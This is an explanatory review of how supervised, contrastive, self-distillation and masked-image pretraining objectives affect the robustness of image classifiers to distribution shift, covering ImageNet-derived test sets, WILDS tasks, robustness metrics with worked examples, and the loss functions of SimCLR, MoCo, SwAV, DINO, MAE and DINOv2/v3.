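# Supervised, Contrastive and Masked Pretraining: Effects on Robustness to Distribution Shift

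## What is pretraining, and how is robustness after transfer measured?

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general dataset before adapting it to a particular task. In image recognition, researchers usually do this because labelled data for the task is scarce. A hospital that wants a tumour detector may have only a few thousand labelled slides, which is very little data for training a network with tens of millions of weights. Its engineers can instead start with a network that another group has trained on millions of photographs and adjust it. Researchers call this "transfer".

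The photographs most often come from ImageNet, a collection that human annotators sorted into classes such as "goldfish" and "parachute". The smaller version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, and the larger one, ImageNet-21k, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*).

A network learns by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a target. Its pretraining objective is the loss it minimises before adaptation. In supervised pretraining, the target is a class label that a person assigned to the image. Three other types of pretraining need no labels. Contrastive pretraining (SimCLR and MoCo) trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and different features for other images. Self-distillation (DINO) trains a student network to match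 a slowly updated teacher network. Masked modelling (MAE, the masked autoencoder) trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts.

The pretraining objective may affect how robust a network is to distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is tested on. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a classifier that can separate tortoises from sea turtles by the background alone, since people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea. This shortcut works on test photographs from the same source but fails on a pencil drawing. Training with class labels rewards any cue that separates the classes, including the background. Objectives without labels reward other things, and experiments are needed to show whether the resulting networks are more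 robust.

### Three ways to use a pretrained network

A pretrained network turns an image *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), called its features. In ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, the list has 768 entries. The next step depends on the transfer method.

Nearest-neighbour classification requires no further training. The experimenter runs every labelled image from the new task through the network and stores the features. To label a new image, the classifier finds the *k* stored images with the most similar features, usually measured by cosine similarity, and outputs their most common label.

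A linear classifier, or linear probe, fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for each class, then picks the class with the largest value of *w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*. With 768 features and 1,000 classes, it fits 769,000 numbers, while the network's 86 million pretrained weights stay fixed. Nearest neighbours and linear probes both use frozen features, so they come closest to measuring the effect of pretraining alone. They can also understate what the network learned, because it may encode a distinction in a form that neither a linear boundary nor a similarity lookup can detect.

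Full fine-tuning gives the network a new final layer and trains all the weights on the new task's labelled data. It usually gives the highest ordinary accuracy and is the common choice in practice. Both pretraining and fine-tuning shape the resulting model, so attributing its robustness to one or the other requires care.

A network with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1k already has a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can be tested on them without adaptation. A contrastive or masked network must first be trained on the ImageNet labels, through a probe or fine-tuning.

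### Test sets built around ImageNet

Six test sets recur in this literature. Each keeps some or all of ImageNet's classes but changes the images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides such sets into synthetic shifts, made by modifying existing images to test robustness, and natural shifts, which consist of unmodified images.

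ImageNet-C is the main synthetic benchmark. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made it by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three add noise, four blur the picture (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, giving 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions and ask researchers who do so to say so. They also supplied one spare corruption per category, which is presumably why *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) lists 19 types. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also mentions that laboratories process the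 images in slightly different ways. Small differences between scores from separate papers therefore mean little.

ImageNet-R covers drawings and other renditions. ImageNet's makers told their annotators to accept only photographs, so artwork is nearly absent from the training data. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched Flickr with phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to select the images that did show a lighthouse, and had graduate students check the result. Because 200 classes are easier to tell apart than 1,000, researchers usually compare results on ImageNet-R with those on ImageNet-200, the ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes, and ignore the network's outputs for the other 800. Measured this way,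 a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network of 50 layers, misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions.

Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch with 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name, took 100 results per class and deleted the irrelevant ones. Where fewer than 50 were left, they flipped and rotated some to reach 50. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 often used as a reference point in this work, classifies 12% of the images correctly.

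ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran them through two ResNet-50 classifiers. They removed any picture that either classifier recognised in any of ten crops, or whose correct class received more than 15% confidence. For example, 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs passed this filter, a further cut for variety left 1,452, and people chose 80 of those by hand. The full dataset has 7,500 images in 200 classes. The researchers estimate human accuracy at about 90%.

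Filtering ImageNet-A against a ResNet-50 affected how other networks score on it. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ImageNet, the curve bent sharply at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate networks scored near chance (0.5%), while above the bend each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The networks used for filtering were also trained on ImageNet labels, so the set consists of images that one kind of supervised network gets wrong. A network trained differently may score higher just because it makes different mistakes, even if it is no more robust.

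*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure as closely as possible to produce ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new images. It used Flickr photographs from about the same years and gave crowd workers the same instructions. Networks still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, though their ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues could recover the old accuracies by keeping only the easiest candidate images, and concluded that the new images are slightly harder. The size of this difference is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues, in their paper on renditions, cite an estimate that the loss shrinks to 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in the selection.

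*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tests models on familiar objects in unusual placements. Crowd workers photographed things in their own homes, with background, rotation and viewpoint assigned at random. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and its terms forbid updating a model on it. Performance fell by 40 to 45%. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that this applies recognition models to cluttered scenes with several objects, when they should receive the object alone. According to Taori and colleagues, he still found a substantial drop after accounting for label problems.

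Taori and colleagues advise against letting one of these test sets stand for the rest. For networks with unusual training, they measured how far accuracy on corrupted images exceeded what ordinary accuracy predicts, and did the same for ImageNet-V2. The correlation between the two was only 0.24. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that some training techniques developed for corruptions do help on ImageNet-R, and that results on synthetic blur track results on 1,000 real blurry photographs. The two findings are compatible, because renditions and blur alter texture, as those techniques do, while ImageNet-V2 differs from ImageNet in ways that nobody has fully described.

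### Tasks with their own training data

In a second design, researchers adapt a pretrained network on labelled images from the new task but hold out one domain for testing. DomainNet, for example, has six domains with the same categories, including paintings, clip art and real photographs. Researchers adapt the network on five domains, test it on the sixth, repeat this with each domain held out in turn and average the six accuracies.

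WILDS, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled, collects shifts that arise in practice. Liu and colleagues use four tasks under its name:

- Camelyon asks whether a tissue slide contains tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, three for training, one for validation and one for the test.
- iWildCam asks which animal species a camera trap recorded, and the test images come from cameras at new locations. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.
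- FMoW asks what people use a piece of land for, judging by satellite images. Training has 34,816 images from Europe and 1,582 from Africa, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region.
- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, after someone has pasted it onto a background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, against 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

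The main score for Waterbirds is also worst-group accuracy, because average accuracy can be misleading. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every image in the two small groups.

In these tasks, the shift is between the adaptation data and the test data, and ImageNet's everyday photographs may resemble neither. For the tumour classifier, a new hospital is a new domain, but the images from all five hospitals look very different from ImageNet photographs. A ranking of pretraining objectives on ImageNet-R may therefore not hold for these tasks.

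### Three measures of robustness

The standard score for ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that network *f* misclassifies under corruption *c* at severity *s*. Then, in per cent,

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f)=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each model's errors by AlexNet's because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. They say any baseline would work. In their table, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, the average of ratios that range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

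A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, clean ones included. AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50 only 23.9%, so part of the fall in mCE from 100 to 76.7 comes from better general accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a "relative mCE", which subtracts the clean error from the corrupted error for both the network and AlexNet before dividing. By that measure, ResNet was no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less.

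The relative accuracy drop corrects for ordinary accuracy in a cruder way. Write acc₁ for accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ for accuracy on the shifted one:

$$\mathrm{drop}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_1(f)-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)}{\mathrm{acc}_1(f)}$$

A network whose accuracy falls from 75% to 63% has a relative drop of 16%. This measure can make a worse network look more robust. In the extreme case, a network that picks classes at random has no drop. A milder case appears in the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues. The plain ResNet-50 falls from 92.1% to 36.1%, a relative drop of 61%, while a version trained to withstand worst-case pixel changes falls from 74.9% to 31.4%, a relative drop of 58%. The second network's relative drop is slightly smaller, although it is less accurate on both test sets.

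Effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues introduced, compares a network with what one would expect of an ordinary network of the same accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here β is a baseline curve fitted to 78 networks trained on ImageNet without any special attention to robustness. It is a straight line when accuracy on shifted data is plotted against ordinary accuracy and both axes are rescaled with the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy. The line fits ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly (*r*² = 1.00) and ObjectNet nearly as well (*r*² = 0.95).

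For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues had already fitted a simpler line, without the rescaling, in which accuracy on ImageNet-V2 equals 1.11 times accuracy on ImageNet, minus 20.2 points. The line predicts 63% for a model with 75% on ImageNet, a loss of 12 points. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes a 12-point loss as usual, and a loss of only 6 points for CLIP, a family of models trained on images with their captions. A model with 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNet-V2 therefore has 69 − 63 = 6 points of effective robustness. A model with 80% on ImageNet and the same 69% on ImageNet-V2 would have almost none, since the line predicts 68.6%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way, so a six-point difference is a real effect, but a half-point difference may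 be due to chance.

The three measures can give conflicting results for the same networks. The example below uses invented figures. In it, AlexNet misclassifies 80% of images under every corruption, and ordinary networks with 70% and 80% accuracy on clean images have 44% and 58% accuracy on corrupted ones, respectively.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | mCE (lower is better) | Relative drop (lower is better) | Effective robustness (higher is better) |
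|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 62.5 | 28.6% | +6 points |
| B | 80% | 60% | 50.0 | 25.0% | +2 points |
| C | 80% | 56% | 55.0 | 30.0% | −2 points |

B does better than A on mCE and relative drop, but A has higher effective robustness. Between A and C, the more accurate network again has the better mCE, but the less accurate one has the better relative drop. B is the best choice for a classifier that has to work in bad weather, because it gets the most corrupted images right. Effective robustness is the measure to use for judging whether A's training contributed anything beyond ordinary accuracy.

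A change in training can raise effective robustness, ρ, while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues also look for higher accuracy on the shifted test set than the same model achieves without the change. The value of ρ also depends on which baseline networks are used to fit the curve. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the curve may depend on architecture for other shifts, and they had to fit it in two pieces on ImageNet-A. The measure is still useful because it helps separate the effect of the kind of training data from the effect of its quantity. Training on a random fraction of ImageNet lowers accuracy but leaves ρ unchanged, at least on ImageNet-V2.

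### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Published pretrained networks differ in far more than their pretraining objective. A supervised ResNet-50 and a masked ViT-L, for example, also differ in architecture and size, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the objective.

A comparison of pretraining methods first has to account for the pretraining images. A network pretrained on a billion Instagram images can do better on ImageNet-R, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram contains renditions, which ImageNet excludes, so drawings are hardly a shift for that network. Fang and colleagues control for this when comparing captions with class labels by training two models on the same images with different losses.

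Architecture by itself affects robustness. With everything else standard, going from ResNet-50 to the deeper ResNet-152 cut the error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 58.7%. The seven pretrained networks of Liu and colleagues include both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B for MoCo and for supervised pretraining, but only a ViT-B for MAE. Comparing MAE with a supervised ResNet-50 would change both the pretraining method and the architecture.

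Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, can have a larger effect on robustness than the extra depth or many of the differences that people attribute to pretraining objectives. Hendrycks and colleagues combined two strong augmentation methods and reduced the ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%, with almost no change on ordinary photographs. Contrastive methods need augmentation because they learn from altered copies of images, and the alterations often include blur and colour changes. Some of their robustness to the blurs in ImageNet-C could come from these alterations, and a supervised network trained with the same ones might share it.

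Pretraining methods that don't use labels often make many more passes over the data than supervised training does. Longer training can raise ordinary accuracy, which by itself tends to raise accuracy under shift. If one network was trained for 300 passes and another for 1,600, we can't attribute a difference in their accuracy under shift to the loss alone.

The adaptation method also affects measured robustness. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, review evidence that full fine-tuning can distort the pretrained features, giving higher accuracy than a linear probe on the new task's own distribution but lower accuracy under shift. Using a linear probe on one network and full fine-tuning on another could therefore reverse the robustness ranking of two pretraining objectives. Different fine-tuning learning rates or numbers of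 passes over the data could also reverse it, even when both papers use the same name for the procedure.

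## What does each pretraining objective train a network to do?

Two pretraining methods can use the same images, architecture and fine-tuning recipe but train the network toward different targets. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes fixed targets, such as class labels or pixels, from targets that a network computes during training. Supervised pretraining and masked autoencoders use fixed targets, while SimCLR, MoCo, SwAV and DINO compute theirs from another view (a randomly altered copy) of the same image.

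Computed targets allow a trivial solution. If the loss required only that two views of an image give the same output, a network could minimize it by giving the same output for every image. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the design of these methods serves to prevent it.

### Supervised pretraining

A supervised network computes a score $s_c$ for each class *c*, just as a linear probe does, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability for the labelled class *y*:

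$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_y)}{\sum_{c}\exp(s_c)}$$

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30.

A network trained on labels can discard variation within a class, but it doesn't have to. For example, a photograph of a goldfish in a bowl has the same label as a photograph of a shoal of goldfish in a pond. The loss is low if both get a high goldfish score, whether or not the features still record the number of fish or the pond. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) object in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* that a label often reduces a rich image to a single concept from a fixed list.

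The network has to keep any information that separates the classes. For ImageNet's many dog breeds, that includes fine differences in coat and ear shape, and for sea turtles it can include the sea in the background.

### Contrastive pretraining: SimCLR and MoCo

SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, starts from a batch of *N* images and makes two views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. An encoder turns each view into features *h*, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*. For any view *i*, the other view of the same image, *j*, is the positive. The remaining 2(*N* − 1) views in the batch are negatives. The loss for the pair is

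$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. This is cross-entropy again, with images in place of classes: the network has to pick the positive out of all the candidates.

Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.8, three negatives have 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 and taking exponentials gives 4.95 for the positive and 1.82, 1.22 and 1.00 for the negatives, which sum to 9.00. The positive's share is 4.95/9.00 = 0.55, and the loss is −log 0.55 ≈ 0.60.

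The network can lower the loss to 0.51 by raising the positive similarity to 0.9, or to 0.53 by reducing the highest negative similarity from 0.3 to 0.1. The negatives prevent collapse because a collapsed network would give all four candidates the same similarity, so the positive's share would be a quarter and the loss would be 1.39.

The temperature determines how much each negative affects training. At 0.5, the three negatives have shares of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.11, and training pushes negatives with larger shares away harder. At 0.07, the value used in MoCo, the same four similarities give a loss below 0.001, so these negatives have almost no effect. Only negatives nearly as similar as the positive would still affect training.

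Chen and colleagues' default batch of 4,096 images supplies 8,190 negatives for every pair, which takes a lot of hardware. MoCo uses a loss of the same form but takes its negatives from a queue of features saved from earlier batches, so a batch of 256 images is enough. Saved features become outdated as the encoder changes. He and colleagues therefore compute them with a second encoder whose weights $\theta_k$ follow the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$ slowly:

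$$\theta_k\leftarrow m\,\theta_k+(1-m)\,\theta_q,\qquad m=0.999$$

Each step moves the second encoder's weights a thousandth of the way towards the first's. Copying the weights across at each step instead gave poor results.

The contrastive loss rewards any cue that identifies the positive, including useless ones. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart. Colour distortion removes this shortcut. Increasing its strength from one eighth to the full setting raised linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur raised it to 64.5%. The same changes lowered a supervised network's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.4%. Contrastive recipes therefore tend to include strong augmentations that designers of supervised recipes would have reason to leave out.

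MoCo's encoders allowed a different shortcut through batch normalisation, which rescales features using statistics of the whole batch. These statistics probably leaked information about which views belonged together, since the network reached a low loss without learning good features. Kaiming He and colleagues fixed this by shuffling the images between processors.

Contrastive training rewards a network for discarding whatever the alterations change. If one view is greenish and the other reddish, hue doesn't help the network match them. Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) write in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* that the image transformations define the invariances in the features. The network has to keep information that survives the alterations and differs between images. That includes differences within a class, because two photographs of goldfish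 are negatives for each other. It can also include the background, since two crops of a sea turtle photograph may both contain the sea.

The features keep some of the information that the loss rewards discarding. After pretraining, experimenters remove the projection head and use *h*, which has 2,048 entries in SimCLR's ResNet-50, compared with 128 for *z*. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, explains that they take the features from just before the last layers because the loss tends to remove information from those layers. Strong alterations can still remove a feature altogether. According to one explanation he reviews, this happens when the alterations change a feature as much as it naturally varies between images, so it no longer helps to tell images apart.

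### SwAV: predicting cluster assignments

SwAV, from the 2020 paper by Caron and colleagues, compares cluster assignments instead of comparing images directly. It has a list of about 3,000 learned vectors, called prototypes, which work as cluster centres. For each view *t*, a softmax over the similarities between its features and the prototypes gives predicted probabilities $p_t$. A separate step gives the view a code $q_t$, also a set of weights over the prototypes. The network then has to predict the code of each view from the features of the other:

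$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SwAV}}=-\sum_k q_s^{(k)}\log p_t^{(k)}-\sum_k q_t^{(k)}\log p_s^{(k)}$$

A network could collapse by assigning every image to one prototype. SwAV prevents this by computing the codes for a whole batch together and requiring the batch to spread equally over the prototypes. With 4,096 images and 3,000 prototypes, each prototype receives a total weight of about 1.4 images. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm finds these codes by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the similarity table, and three rounds are enough in practice. When batches are too small to spread over the prototypes, SwAV adds about 3,000 saved features, while contrastive methods typically store 65,000.

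Unlike SimCLR, SwAV doesn't push every pair of different images apart, because two photographs may share a prototype. The network can therefore discard differences within a cluster, much as a network trained on labels can discard differences within a class, but the clusters come from the images rather than from labels. In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained SwAV on Instagram photographs. They point out that what such a model learns depends on the variation in its training data.

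The SwAV paper also introduced multi-crop, which gives the network several small, low-resolution crops along with two ordinary ones and trains it to predict the codes of the ordinary crops from the small ones. Adding multi-crop to SimCLR and two clustering methods raised their ImageNet accuracy by two to four points, so part of the difference between published methods comes from the choice of crops.

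### DINO: a student and a teacher

DINO uses a student and a teacher network with the same architecture, and needs neither negatives nor a clustering step. Each network turns a view into *K* scores, and a softmax turns these into *K* probabilities, as if there were *K* unnamed classes.

From every image, Caron and colleagues take two large crops, each typically covering more than half the picture, and several small ones. The teacher receives only the large crops and the student receives all of them. For each large crop *x* and every other crop *x′*, the student's probabilities $P_s$ should match the teacher's probabilities $P_t$:

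$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}=-\sum_{x\in\{x_1,x_2\}}\;\sum_{x'\neq x}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_t^{(k)}(x)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(x')$$

With two large crops and eight small ones, there are 18 pairs per image. The loss updates only the student. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, as in MoCo, with a rate that rises from 0.996 to 1 over training. The teacher performs better than the student throughout, which Caron and colleagues liken to the effect of averaging several models.

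Centring and sharpening the teacher's scores prevents collapse. Centring subtracts the scores' running average over recent batches. Sharpening divides the scores by a low temperature before the softmax. The teacher's temperature rises from 0.04 to 0.07 during training, while the student's is 0.1.

Suppose a teacher with three outputs has collapsed and gives every image the scores 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0. At a temperature of 0.04, these become probabilities of 0.918, 0.075 and 0.006, and the student can match them by giving every image the same output. With centring, the running average approaches the same three scores, so subtracting it leaves zeros and each probability becomes one third. Centring stops one output from dominating, but by itself it would lead to a different collapse, in which all outputs are equally likely for every image.

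Sharpening counteracts that. If one image's first score is 0.1 above the average, the student's temperature of 0.1 would give it a probability of 0.58, while the teacher's temperature of 0.04 gives it 0.86. Small differences between images therefore become confident targets, which the student can match only by distinguishing between the images.

Like SimCLR, DINO trains a network to discard what the alterations change, in this case colour, blur and solarisation (inverting the bright pixels). The student also has to predict the teacher's output for most of the dog from a small crop that may show only an ear or a paw, so features that link parts to whole objects help. If the small crop contains only grass, the student has to predict the teacher's output for the dog from the grass.

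### MAE: reconstructing hidden patches

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. The masked autoencoder (MAE) cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and hides 75% of them at random. The encoder, a vision transformer, processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and placeholders marking the positions of the 147 hidden patches, and predicts the hidden pixels. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, so the decoder predicts 112,896 numbers per image.

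The loss is the mean squared error over the set *M* of hidden patches, where $x_i$ contains the true values of patch *i* and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{\lVert\hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2}{768}$$

The visible patches don't count. After pretraining, experimenters discard the decoder and give the encoder complete images.

Hiding most of the patches makes the task hard enough to be useful. If only a few were missing, a network could fill the gaps by continuing lines and textures from the neighbouring patches. When He and colleagues varied the share of hidden patches, linear-probe accuracy was 73.5% with 75% of patches hidden, compared with 54.6% at the worst share. The language model BERT, by contrast, hides only about 15% of the words.

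A network that has to predict pixels must keep information about colour, brightness and texture, because these help it fill in neighbouring patches. It can discard details that don't help it predict the hidden parts, such as random sensor noise. The squared error also limits what the network gains from very fine patterns. For a hidden patch of alternating black and white stripes, with values 0 and 1, predicting the stripes shifted by one stripe gives an error of 1, while predicting plain grey gives 0.25. Grey is therefore the better guess if the visible patches don't show where the stripes fall.

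MAE has no second view to match, so its loss does not reward invariance to colour or blur. It also works with very little augmentation. A fine-tuned ViT-L reached 84.0% on ImageNet with no augmentation and 84.9% with random crops. Adding colour changes to the crops lowered the result to 84.3%.

Much of what MAE encodes is hard to use without fine-tuning. The encoder reached 84.9% accuracy with full fine-tuning but only 73.5% with a linear probe. When the decoder had one block instead of eight, linear-probe accuracy fell to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy barely changed, at 84.8%. He et al. explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, so a deeper decoder takes over that work and leaves the encoder's output more abstract.

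They also tried normalising each hidden patch first, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the patch's overall brightness and contrast from the target, and it raised fine-tuned accuracy to 85.4%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *iBOT* that raw-pixel targets waste a network's capacity on high-frequency detail.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3: self-distillation with hidden patches

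iBOT hides patches but uses the teacher's output as the target in place of the pixels. The student receives a view with some patches hidden, the teacher receives the same view complete, and the student has to predict the teacher's probabilities at each hidden position. With *M* again for the hidden patches,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\sum_k P_{t,i}^{(k)}\log P_{s,i}^{(k)}$$

In iBOT, the student predicts the teacher's output for each hidden patch rather than the patch's exact colours. Zhou and colleagues combine this task with DINO's whole-image loss, which makes the teacher's outputs meaningful. iBOT also hides much less of the image than MAE does. Half the time it hides nothing, and otherwise it hides between 10% and 50% of the patches.

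DINOv2 is a larger-scale version of this combination. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, use both losses, each with its own projection head, and replace DINO's centring with SwAV's Sinkhorn–Knopp step. They also add the KoLeo term, which penalises features that lie close together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance from image *i*'s features to those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. Halving every distance raises the penalty by 0.69. Like SimCLR's negatives, the penalty pushes images' features apart, but it pushes each image away from only its nearest neighbour.

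DINOv3 begins with the same ingredients. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, give the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KoLeo}}$$

and train a network of about seven billion parameters for a million steps. In long runs like this, ImageNet accuracy kept rising, but segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel, got worse after about 200,000 steps. The features of individual patches were becoming more similar to the feature of the whole image and losing information about their own location. In effect, the whole-image loss had come to dominate the patch loss.

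Gram anchoring, the new part of DINOv3, repairs this. For an image with *P* patches, let *X* be the table of patch features, scaled to unit length, with one row per patch. The Gram matrix *XX*ᵀ then holds the similarity of every patch to every other. The added loss compares the student's Gram matrix with that of the "Gram teacher", an earlier state of the teacher network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\rVert_F^2$$

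This term is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The features can keep changing as long as the similarities between patches stay roughly the same. Siméoni and colleagues add the term only after the first million steps, and segmentation improves within the next 10,000.

These combinations don't fit the usual division into families. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) treats MAE as the example of masked modelling and DINOv3 as the example of self-distillation, yet DINOv3 also learns by predicting hidden patches. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) calls DINOv2 "contrastive-style", although DINOv2 has no explicit negatives. Englert and Dubbelman trained networks with several objectives on the same video frames for 80,000 steps each, and DINOv2-style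 training gave the best overall results. The short training may have disadvantaged MAE, which keeps improving over very long training. Their comparison also concerns general performance, and doing well on that need not mean robustness to distribution shift.

A robust DINOv2 or DINOv3 model is weak evidence that self-distillation improves robustness more than masked modelling does, because its training combines the two. Both models also learn from datasets far larger than ImageNet-1k. The smaller released versions mostly learn by distillation, copying the outputs of the largest model, so a DINOv3 ViT-L has a different training history from an MAE ViT-L.

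### What these losses predict about robustness

The predictions below are hypotheses derived from the losses and recipes, and experiments may contradict them. They apply most directly to frozen features.

For corrupted images, the alterations used in pretraining should matter most. Several of them resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C:

| Method | Alterations in the original recipe | Similar corruptions in ImageNet-C |
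|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Crops, flips, colour distortion, blur | Blurs, brightness, contrast |
| MoCo (first version) | Crops, flips, colour changes, greyscale | Brightness, contrast |
| DINO | Large and small crops, colour changes, blur, solarisation | Blurs, brightness, contrast |
| MAE | Crops | None |

SimCLR and DINO should therefore do well on blur, brightness and contrast, and have no particular advantage on noise or JPEG compression.

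MAE's objective could either hurt or help robustness to corruptions. Its features have to record colour and texture, so a corruption that changes these should shift the features and mislead a linear probe. But reconstructing an image from a quarter of its patches also requires large-scale structure, which fine noise mostly leaves intact. If the first effect is stronger, frozen MAE features should be fragile, and fine-tuning should remove much of the problem by training the network to ignore details irrelevant to the labels.

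Drawings and other renditions change colour and texture but keep much of an object's shape. Colour distortion during pretraining makes colour a less reliable cue, which should give SimCLR, MoCo and DINO some advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. MAE has to keep both colour and texture, so it should do worst with frozen features. Supervised features could still generalise better to an oddly drawn goldfish, because a label groups thousands of goldfish that differ in shape, pose and lighting. Two views of one photograph always show the same goldfish, and cropping or changing colours doesn't produce that kind of variation.

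None of the objectives gives a strong reason to expect robustness to new backgrounds. Supervised training encourages a network to use background cues that predict the class. Contrastive training and DINO encourage it to use background cues that help match two crops of the same image, and DINO's small crops may even strengthen the link between an object and its usual surroundings. MAE trains the network to reconstruct hidden background as well as hidden objects. On Waterbirds, all of these networks should encode both the bird and its background, and the result should depend on which of the two is easier for the final classifier to use.

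Pretraining without labels might work better for images unlike ImageNet's, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. A supervised network may have discarded details that a tumour classifier needs but an ImageNet classifier doesn't, while MAE's objective directly rewards keeping them. Invariance to colour would help a classifier at a new hospital if hospitals stain their slides differently, but it would remove useful evidence where colour separates two species or two types of tissue.

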